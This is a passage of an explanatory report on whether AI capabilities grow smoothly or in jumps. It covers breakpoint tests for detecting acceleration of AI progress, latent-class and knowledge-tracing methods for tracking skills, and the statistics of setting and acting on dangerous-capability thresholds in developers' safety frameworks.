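*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which performance plateaus or gets worse with scale, and argues that no simple formula covers all tasks. It proposes a neural network that learns from many AI models' past scores how such curves tend to continue. On 66 tasks, the network had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. Good forecasts are thus possible without assuming that the underlying ability is continuous or discrete, and they don't establish which it is.

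### Steps at one level, curves at another

Most of these results are compatible with one another because they describe different levels.

| Level | Pattern | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One answer within one run | Probability of the correct token jumps (Baherwani and colleagues) | Discrete states |
| One skill across repeated runs | Two clusters, even under continuous loss (Zhao and colleagues) | Discrete states |
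| Chance of acquiring the skill as size grows | Mostly gradual, with a possible minimum size (Zhao and colleagues) | Continuous growth |
| Average benchmark score as compute grows | Often smooth and predictable (Krajewski and colleagues; van Adrichem and colleagues) | Continuous growth, but discrete skills could produce it |
| Average loss over all text | Power law (Michaud and colleagues) | Neither |

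Developers can reasonably use a continuous curve to forecast an average score. But even if the average over many runs is easy to predict, they should allow for two very different outcomes when judging whether a particular trained model can do a particular task.

### From small networks to frontier models

The evidence for discrete states comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier. The Pythia models had at most 410 million parameters, and the largest model that Zhao and colleagues retrained had 1.5 billion. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated capabilities.

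In both studies, the split between runs tended to disappear once the networks were well above the size the task required. A frontier model is unlikely to fail to learn copying or numbered lists by chance. If the same mechanism operates at every scale, chance will instead affect skills near the limit of what a frontier model can learn, such as completing a long and unfamiliar project. This is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

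There is some evidence that seeds matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of language models that differed only in their seed. After an early period of divergence, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The convergence was weaker for rare words, and models can agree in their average predictions but still differ in specific skills. Zhao and colleagues saw this in the Qwen runs, where training loss had a single peak but MMLU loss did not.

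The artificial tasks probably exaggerate how discrete real skills are. Adding 40-digit numbers requires one procedure that works at every step, and an almost correct procedure fails nearly every time. Much professional work isn't structured this way. A legal memo can be slightly better or worse, and its author can make up for weak research with good judgment.

Partial reinitialisation could bias the results in either direction. All 80 Qwen runs inherited most of their layers from the same pretrained network, so they may vary less than 80 models trained from scratch would. But replacing the output layer with random values destroys the model's ability to answer in the right format, and the researchers then measured which runs recovered it. Models in ordinary pretraining never have to recover from such damage, so the clusters may partly result from the reinitialisation.

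Frontier developers can't repeat a full training run hundreds of times, so when a new AI model does something its predecessor couldn't, outsiders can't tell whether the new training recipe made success likely or the run was lucky. Similarly, a failure in one run doesn't prove that other models of that size can't learn the skill.

The largest recent gains also followed the introduction of reasoning training, but the experiments with repeated seeds covered only pretraining and continued training on text. A developer could study reasoning training with less compute by starting from one pretrained model, repeating a short period of this training with a few dozen seeds, and applying the dip test to the results on each skill.

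## Detecting a sudden capability gain

Even without repeated runs, developers can watch for sudden gains between one AI model or checkpoint and the next. If ability is continuous, a sudden gain is a jump in ability, a lasting increase in its rate of growth, or both:

$$C(t)=a+bt+J\cdot\mathbf{1}[t\ge t_0]+d\cdot\max(0,\,t-t_0).$$

Here $b$ is the old pace, $J$ is the size of the jump at time $t_0$, and $d$ is the change in pace from then on. If skills are all-or-nothing, a sudden gain is a change of mastery state, in which an AI model learns a skill it lacked. The saltus model allows for both kinds of change.

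A jump in ability is easy to confuse with faster growth. Suppose ability has been growing by 14 points a year. In one scenario, it jumps by 7 points and then grows at the old pace. In another, it starts growing by 28 points a year without a jump. After one month, the gains are 8.2 and 2.3 points. After six months, both are 14. After a year, they are 21 and 28. An analyst whose only new data point is an AI model released at six months cannot tell the scenarios apart, though they imply different forecasts.

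### Searching for a breakpoint

Ho and colleagues built a test for accelerations on top of their capability scale. It has four steps:

1. Estimate every AI model's capability from its benchmark scores.
2. Keep only the models that set a record when they came out.
3. Fit a line with one change of slope, and let the algorithm choose the date of the change, or breakpoint.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one, and raise an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold such as 2.

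The test was tried on simulated histories in which the true pace of capability growth was known. A typical history had 600 invented AI models spread over ten years, each taking a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models accelerated, and took longer if only a quarter of them did.

The amount of noise mattered most, for reasons that a simple calculation can show. Suppose the old trend is known exactly, one record-setting model appears each month after the breakpoint, and each capability estimate is typically off by $\sigma$. The standard error of the new slope is then

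$$\text{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_k t_k^2}},$$

where $t_k$ is the time from the breakpoint to model $k$. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 units, the standard error is 0.16 units a year after three months and 0.02 after twelve. With four times the noise, it is 0.64 after three months, which is more than the whole normal pace of 0.55.

Over longer periods the standard error falls roughly as $t^{-3/2}$, so the time needed to reach a given precision grows as $\sigma^{2/3}$. With eight times the noise, detection should therefore take four times as long, and in the simulations it took 4.1 times as long.

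By the same calculation, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, because it increases the slope by three times as much. But Ho and colleagues found that detection was only slightly faster. One possible reason is that the test sometimes raises an alarm by chance, whatever the size of the acceleration.

In simulated histories with no acceleration, the algorithm's false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Letting the algorithm choose the breakpoint probably raises this rate, because it can pick the date after which random errors look most like an acceleration.

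Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the test would detect this 90% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration only to 37%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. They also call the test ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for analyzing data repeatedly as they are collected.

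On the real data, the algorithm put the breakpoint in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 for raising an alarm. A sudden gain could still have occurred, because the test would miss even a true doubling about half the time, since the estimated ratio is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7 and moved the breakpoint to mid-2024.

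### Comparing curves by their forecasts

An alternative is to test which curve would have best forecast later results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a breakpoint, an exponential and separate lines for models with and without reasoning training. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest data and measured its errors over the next six months, then repeated this, adding one observation each time.

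Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times faster, so the change in 2024 involved a jump as well as a steeper slope. Ho and colleagues' test has no term for a jump, so a jump would affect its estimate of the slope or the date of the breakpoint.

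The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line forecast best. It gives AI models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the outcome. The acceleration may have been smaller in fields where answers are harder to check.

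### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026 Anthropic used a version of the breakpoint test to help decide whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. The test concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, the AECI, which draws on about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

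Anthropic fitted two lines to its own record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three releases before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint one release later, at Claude Opus 4.6.

The second figure depends almost entirely on one AI model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview two months apart, so a 2-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope between them by about 12 points a year. That score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make the model look more or less exceptional.

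To guard against false alarms, Anthropic refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. This checks whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. It concluded that the upward bend was real but gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling of pace to AI:

- Staff who had worked on the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI models.
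- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution came from earlier models.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up by much less.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

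The first reason is the most direct, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances confidential. The second is sound, but it concerns what caused the bend more than the pace of progress. If earlier AI models had caused the bend, the feedback that Anthropic worries about would already have begun.

The third reason depends on how much a productivity gain speeds up progress, which is disputed. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observed, or about a 40-fold gain. If the pace of progress grows as a power of researchers' output, the exponent is ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated a factor of 1.75 for the same gain.

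Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration due to AI, reasoning that if there is no overall acceleration, there is none due to AI either. But this inference could fail if, for example, AI assistance sped up research while growth in computing power slowed, and the two effects cancelled out.

### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about 1 point above the older trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. On its own, this smaller gain suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, perhaps because Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, however, because the test uses only models that set records. Such a test leaves out ordinary releases that suggest the pace hasn't changed.

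Later releases make a pure jump less likely. In Epoch AI's list of public scores, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 150.0 in November 2025, or 13.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, a rate of 25 points a year, or 1.9 times the earlier pace. These rates use only the first and last model in each period, and Bogaart and colleagues warn that the score for Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

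In October, METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to several readings. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the assessment's chart of AECI scores in several ways. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone doesn't explain the scores, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper fits quite well.

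The cause is still in dispute. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models sped up roughly twofold in 2024 and took the lead, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and caught up, so the industry's frontier did not double its pace twice. The blogger therefore suspects that large-scale reasoning training, which explains the first acceleration, reached Anthropic later, and that AI coding assistance may not be needed to explain the second.

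A change of leader can look like an acceleration of the whole field, which is a good reason to look at each developer separately. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic took most of another year to expand this kind of training enough to steepen its trend.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 a different continuous measure showed a much sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The record covers 13 released or internal models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence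 post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and 0.76 means 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last.

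Part of the break may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports concerns that the sample of code is small and that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens contained 5% more text on average, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. This increase would hide real progress in the earlier period and exaggerate the ratio between the slopes, but it could not cause the fall in 2026.

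A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, the steep period includes progress that was delayed during the flat one. METR's two lines imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year between GPT-4's release and November 2026, which is 2.2 times the slow pace rather than seven times. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

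The break also appears in different years in pretraining loss and in the ECI. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI rose from 126 to 153. Lorica (2026) similarly reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage of training. Someone monitoring only pretraining loss would therefore have missed the acceleration of 2024.

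Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the accompanying charts include three unreleased models, and that the latest, from November, has a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2. Outsiders who rely on public releases will therefore detect a break later than the developer can.

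### Following a skill between two states

Breakpoint tests check for changes along a general scale. If skills are all-or-nothing, researchers would instead track each skill and estimate when an AI model acquires it.

*Latent transition analysis*, which Linda Collins and Stuart Wugalter described in 1992, extends latent class analysis to repeated tests. Respondents belong to a class at each test and can change class in between. For two tests with answer patterns $x_1$ and $x_2$, the probability of both patterns is

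$$P(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\pi_a\,\tau_{ab}\,P(x_1\mid a)\,P(x_2\mid b),$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of respondents who start in class $a$ and $\tau_{ab}$ is the probability of moving from class $a$ to class $b$. Analysts usually assume that a class has the same success rates at both tests, so that it keeps its meaning.

Suppose 20% of a set of training runs have a skill at one checkpoint. By the next checkpoint, 30% of the runs without the skill have gained it and 2% of the runs with it have lost it. The share with the skill rises to 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.3, or about 44%.

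The method is meant to separate changes in mastery from errors in the answers. If an AI model with the skill succeeds 90% of the time, it will solve exactly one of two test items 18% of the time, even if its mastery hasn't changed. Testing several items per skill at each checkpoint makes it possible to tell the two apart.

Latent transition analysis needs many respondents, in this case training runs, to estimate the probabilities of moving between classes. It would suit an experiment that repeats training with dozens of random seeds, but a frontier developer with one training run sees each skill appear at most once.

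*Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s for teaching software, works on one learner at a time. A skill is either mastered or not, and the software updates the probability of mastery after each answer. It uses a guessing probability $g$, a slip probability $s$, a learning probability $\tau$ and a starting probability of mastery. If that probability is $p$ before a right answer, it becomes

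$$p'=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)g}$$

after the answer, and $p'+(1-p')\tau$ once the learner has had a chance to learn. After a wrong answer, the first step uses $s$ in place of $1-s$ and $1-g$ in place of $g$.

Suppose the initial probability of mastery is $p=0.2$, the probability of a right answer without mastery is $g=0.2$, the probability of a wrong answer despite mastery is $s=0.1$, and the probability of learning after each answer is $\tau=0.1$. A right answer raises the probability of mastery to 0.53, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.58. After a second right answer and another chance of learning, it is 0.87. If the first answer is wrong, the probability drops to 0.03, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.13.

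Two changes would make this method suitable for AI checkpoints. First, the learning step should come between checkpoints rather than between items, because an AI model's weights change only during training, whereas students can learn from each exercise. Second, the method should include a probability of losing a skill. The basic version assumes that learners never do, but further training can damage an AI model's existing abilities. This second change makes the method a form of latent transition analysis.

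Basic knowledge tracing has generally predicted students' answers less accurately than latent trait models, mainly because it treats all students as equally able and all problems on a skill as equally hard. In *Integrating Knowledge Tracing and Item Response Theory* (2014), Khajah and colleagues found that a combined model with ability, difficulty and two mastery states was about as accurate as item response theory and could also describe learning. This result supports including differences in ability but doesn't show whether mastery is discrete.

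### A new skill on 20 of 400 items

Suppose an AI model answers 200 of 400 items correctly at one checkpoint, including 2 of the 20 items that need a particular skill. At the next checkpoint it answers 18 of those 20 correctly, up from 10% to 90%, and nothing else has changed. Its total score rises from 200 to 216, or from 50% to 54%.

The gain is hard to notice in a trait analysis of the totals. If each answer to the other items were an independent coin toss, the totals of two checkpoints would typically differ by 14 items through luck, so a rise of 16 is unremarkable. If the test had the same slope as ARC-AGI in the ECI, the rise would equal 0.8 ECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

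In a two-state analysis, the gain is unmistakable. If a model answers 90% of items correctly with the skill and 10% without it, each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine and each wrong answer divides them by nine. Eighteen right answers and two wrong ones therefore multiply the odds by $9^{16}$, or nearly two quadrillion. Far fewer items would be enough. Even if the probability of mastery was only 2% beforehand, four right answers out of five would raise it to 94%.

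An analyst using a latent trait model can also detect the gain by checking individual answers against the model's predictions. If ability rises enough to take the total score from 50% to 54%, success on the 20 hard items should rise only from 10% to about 12%, so 18 correct answers on those items would stand out. The latent class model's advantage therefore comes more from knowing which 20 items to group together than from assuming two states.

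Analysts must decide which test items make up a skill before they see the results. If an AI model answered the same 400 true-or-false items twice by tossing a coin, about 100 items would change from wrong to right by luck. An analyst who then called those 100 items a skill would see success on it rise from 0% to 100%.

### The cost of watching 100 skills

The more skills an evaluator watches, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If each of 100 independent skills has a 1% chance of a false alarm at a given checkpoint, the chance of at least one at that checkpoint is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

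The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence. The table shows the chance of reaching various scores on a skill with 20 items, both by luck at a 10% success rate without mastery and after a partial gain that raises the rate to 30%.

| Right answers needed for an alarm | False alarm on one skill | Expected false alarms on 100 skills | Chance of detecting a gain to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 4.3 | 76% |
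| 6 or more | 1.1% | 1.1 | 58% |
| 8 or more | 0.04% | 0.04 | 23% |

A jump from 10% to 90% success would pass any of these cut-offs almost every time, but the stricter rules miss partial gains. An evaluator can therefore monitor many all-or-nothing skills with few items each, while graded skills require either more items per skill or a tolerance for false alarms.

Retesting is a better remedy than a very strict cut-off. An evaluator could use the cut-off of five right answers and give 20 new items for each skill that raises an alarm. Requiring a second alarm cuts the expected number of false alarms from 4.3 to 0.2 but still catches 58% of partial gains, while the strictest rule in the table catches 23%. The second set should be new because an AI model may repeat its lucky answers on the same items.

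These figures hold only if false alarms on different skills are independent, and often they won't be. If an AI model starts writing answers in the format that the scoring program requires, it may seem to gain dozens of skills at once. A few items that test only the format would help rule this out.

### True jumps and rapid growth

Even after retesting confirms an alarm, it may be unclear whether the skill appeared in a jump or grew smoothly but fast. A two-state model can't distinguish these cases, because it represents both as a switch. Suppose success on a skill rises gradually over five checkpoints, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With 20 items at each checkpoint, a model with fixed success rates of 10% and 90% would classify the skill as absent at the second checkpoint and present at the fourth, with near certainty both times. The score of about six at the second checkpoint is evidence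 against the two-state assumption, since an AI model without the skill would score that high only 1% of the time.

Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed stricter criteria for children's development in 1992, in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*. They drew on catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual causes can have abrupt effects. In its best-known example, the cusp, behaviour $x$ settles where

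$$x^3-\beta x-\alpha=0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a gradually changing cause, such as the amount of training, and $\beta$ determines whether the response is smooth or abrupt. If $\beta$ is zero or negative, each $\alpha$ has one solution, and $x$ changes smoothly.

If $\beta$ is 3, $x$ has two stable values whenever $\alpha$ is between −2 and 2. Starting in the lower state, $x$ rises gradually to −1 as $\alpha$ rises to 2, then jumps to 2 because the lower state disappears. If $\alpha$ then falls, $x$ stays in the upper state until $\alpha$ reaches −2. Values of $x$ between −1 and 1 are unstable, so observers should almost never see them.

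The theory predicts eight signs of such a transition. Four of them translate readily into tests of AI models.

| Test | Jump between two stable states | Rapid smooth growth |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of many runs at the same stage of training | Two peaks | One peak that moves upwards |
| Scores between the peaks | Rare, however often one saves checkpoints | Common once checkpoints are close enough |
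| Raising the cause slowly, then lowering it | The skill appears at one level and disappears at a lower one | It appears and disappears at the same level |
| Disturbing the AI model slightly near the transition | Slow recovery, or a switch to the other state | Quick recovery |

Two peaks don't rule out a continuous cause, so the dip test from the seed experiments needs support from the other signs.

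Intermediate scores are informative only if checkpoints are close together. If a change takes 200 training steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000, there is only a 20% chance that a checkpoint falls within the change. The other 80% of the time, a smooth change will look like a jump. The developer can return to the last checkpoint before the change and repeat that stretch of training with the same data, saving every 20 steps, which would give about ten checkpoints within the change.

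The answers to individual items at an intermediate checkpoint are also worth examining. If the AI model always solves the same ten of the 20 items and always fails the rest, the "skill" consists of smaller all-or-nothing parts that the model acquired at different times.

The third sign, *hysteresis*, is harder to explain by smooth growth. Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas looked for it in 2001 with balance-scale problems in which the weights were equal and the difference in distance first grew and then shrank. Some children began to use distance once the difference was large, and kept using it at smaller differences they had ignored before.

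A researcher could slowly raise the share of an AI model's training examples that are relevant to a skill until the skill appears, then lower the share again. If the skill persisted at a share too small to have produced it, that would be evidence of two stable states. The researcher would have to train at each share until performance settled, because a model that was slowly forgetting the skill would also retain it for a while.

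Experiments to detect sudden gains are most practical in small networks because each experiment needs many checkpoints or repeated runs. A frontier developer could at least save checkpoints more often and test them on new items. Outsiders see only released models, often months apart, so they can establish that a skill is new but not how quickly it developed.

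## Setting thresholds for capability evaluations

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous or significant ability at which a developer has committed to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The decision to act is binary, even if the ability comes in degrees.

If ability is continuous, someone has to choose where to set the threshold. Test results show where an AI model lies on the scale but not which levels are dangerous, so the choice has to be justified by something outside the data, such as an estimate of the harm an AI model could do at each level. If ability consists of mastery states, a boundary already exists between them, and enough data could reveal it as a gap between two groups of results. Someone still has to judge whether the skill is dangerous, but doesn't have to choose a cutoff level.

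Ruscio and Ruscio, in *A structure-based approach to psychological assessment*, argue that psychologists should match their method to the structure of what they measure, placing people on a scale if it is continuous and assigning them to classes if it is categorical. Matching the two reduces measurement error and makes an efficient cutting score easier to find. The structure of most AI skills is still in dispute, but developers need thresholds before researchers settle it.

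### Pass marks in education

Exam boards face the same problem when they set a pass mark. In the *Angoff method*, introduced in 1971, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each item correctly. The sum of these chances is the pass mark. Biosecurity experts could do the same for an AI model that is only just dangerous. If they estimated its chances of completing five tasks as 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the threshold would be three tasks out of five.

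The *bookmark method* uses a latent trait model. Panellists receive the items in order of difficulty and place a bookmark where a borderline candidate would no longer have a good chance of success, often defined as two in three. The threshold is the ability that gives a two-in-three chance on the bookmarked item, which under the Rasch model is 0.69 units above the item's difficulty. If a good chance is defined as 50% instead, the threshold equals the item's difficulty, and at 80% it is 1.39 units above. The choice of probability therefore changes the threshold unless the panel moves its bookmark to compensate.

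METR's time horizon depends on a similar convention, the chosen success rate. With the invented slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, an AI model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time completes 5.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. It would cross a threshold of one eight-hour working day at a 50% success rate but not at 80%.

Latent class methods set the threshold from the test results. Suppose a test has 20 items, and AI models with a skill answer each item correctly 90% of the time, while those without it do so 15% of the time. If both groups are equally common, a model with 11 correct answers has a 61% chance of having the skill, and one with 10 has a 3% chance. The threshold is therefore 11, the lowest score at which a model is more likely than not to have the skill. The exact threshold matters little here, because about 99% of models with the skill score 15 or more, and about 99% of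 those without it score 7 or less.

Developers also set thresholds by comparing models with people. Anthropic used the 75th percentile of human participants and the best human result as thresholds for a test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. Claude Mythos Preview passed the 75th percentile on both parts of the test but did not pass the best human result on either. Such thresholds are easy to understand, but they show how an AI model ranks among experts rather than how much harm it could do.

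### When to act on an uncertain result

Let $p$ be the probability that an AI model is above the threshold, $F$ the cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary delay, and $M$ the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and not acting has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is therefore cheaper if

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards once $p$, the probability that the AI model is above the threshold, exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer should therefore often add safeguards to a model that is probably below the threshold.

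On a continuous scale, suppose the estimated capability is $\hat C$, its standard error is $s$ and the cut is $c$. With normally distributed errors and no other information,

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat C-c}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability reaches 4.8% when the estimate is 1.67 standard errors below the cut. With a standard error of 2 points, the developer should act 3.3 points early. If a miss is 100 times as costly, it should act 4.7 points early.

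People who disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm will choose different thresholds on a continuum, but they may choose the same one when the states are well separated. In the 20-item example, the threshold is 11 right answers whether a miss is as bad as a false alarm or 20 times as bad, because a model with 10 right answers has only a 3% chance of having the skill.

The rule treats every miss as equally bad, which suits latent classes better than a continuous trait. If harm rises with capability, the threshold can be derived by comparing that harm with the cost of safeguards. Let $H(C)$ be the expected harm that safeguards would prevent at capability $C$, and let $K$ be their cost. Safeguards are worthwhile once $H(C)$ exceeds $K$, so the threshold belongs where the two are equal. Small errors in placing it do little damage, because costs and benefits are nearly equal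 around that point. $H(C)$ is hard to estimate, however, and no benchmark measures it.

### Ruling out a skill after repeated failures

If skills are all-or-nothing, a developer can rule one out by watching an AI model fail. Let $c$ now be the chance of success on an item with the skill, and $g$ the chance without it. After $n$ failures in a row,

$$\text{odds of mastery}=\text{prior odds}\times\left(\frac{1-c}{1-g}\right)^{n}.$$

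If models that have mastered a capability succeed on 90% of attempts and models that lack it succeed on 15%, five failures multiply the odds of mastery by about 0.00002. Starting from even odds, the probability of mastery falls to roughly one in 44,000.

The result is very different with the success rate of 53% that Liu and colleagues estimated for AI models classed as having every required skill. Five failures multiply the odds of mastery by only 0.05. Starting from even odds, the probability of mastery is still 4.9%, just above the level at which a developer should act if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows how many failures would bring the probability below that level.

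| Probability of mastery before testing | Failures needed if masters succeed 90% of the time | Failures needed if masters succeed 53% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 |

Failure is least informative on very hard tasks. If even AI models with the skill succeed only 20% of the time, five failures multiply the odds that a model has the skill by 0.74, which is only a small reduction. Realistic tests of dangerous abilities tend to be long and difficult, so a developer may need many attempts, or easier tasks that isolate the skill, before failures are good evidence that a model lacks it.

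### When testers miss an AI model's best performance

An AI model can also fail a test because of poor *elicitation*, meaning that its testers didn't draw out its best performance. In one of Anthropic's tests, AI models speed up a piece of code. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools), short of the eight-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code 427 times faster, past the 40-hour mark.

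Ordinary oversights have similar effects. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle, and reran the affected tests. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

Poor elicitation makes failures occur together, which breaks local independence. Suppose there is a probability $u$ that the testing method hides the skill completely, so that a model with it performs like one without it. The factor that multiplies the odds after $n$ failures becomes

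$$(1-u)\left(\frac{1-c}{1-g}\right)^{n}+u,$$

which never falls below $u$. If $u$ is 10%, even a thousand failures leave a model that started at even odds with a 9% probability of mastery. To get below 4.8%, the developer must be more than 95% sure that its elicitation worked. Beyond a certain point, a second team with different tools is worth more than extra items.

Success on a task is more reliable evidence than failure, because poor elicitation can make an AI model fail a task it could solve but can't make it solve one that is beyond it. On a continuous scale, poor elicitation lowers the capability estimate. If it might have lowered the estimate by 5 points, the developer should add up to 5 points to its safety margin.

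### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly describe their thresholds as things an AI model either can or can't do, but the evidence they use is often a matter of degree.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds. Until May, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. Significance is a matter of degree, and Anthropic conceded in April that, read literally, the threshold already applied to many AI models because they made people more productive in general. The new wording covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This is closer to a state that a model is either in or not in, though deciding what counts as a substitute still requires judgement.

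The threshold for automated AI research combines both kinds of wording. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. The pace of progress is continuous, so doubling is a chosen cutoff. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, and a doubled pace would give a factor of 81. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July, and admits that it has been hard to make measurable.

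OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. This is roughly the distinction between a difference in amount and a difference in kind. In cybersecurity, an AI model is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, though "many" and "well-protected" are matters of degree. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version for leaving out the details of the capability tests and the responses to Critical capability.

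Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a *critical capability level* as the minimal set of capabilities an AI model needs to cause severe harm along a particular path. This resembles the DINA rule, under which one missing skill is enough for failure. If harm required five independent capabilities and a model had a 60% chance of having each, the chance that it had all five would be about 8%. But capabilities tend to rise together, so the true figure would be higher, and a human accomplice might supply whatever the model lacks. In April, Google added lower *tracked capability levels* for significant but less severe risks.

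| Developer | Example of a threshold | Evidence | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacing its whole research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Task scores, capability trend, staff judgement | Regular risk reports, with no fixed numerical buffer |
| OpenAI | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Extra safeguards once it cannot rule the threshold out |
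| Google | Having all the capabilities needed for a path to severe harm | Early-warning evaluations and expert assessments | Alert thresholds meant to trigger before the critical level |

### Safety margins and testing intervals

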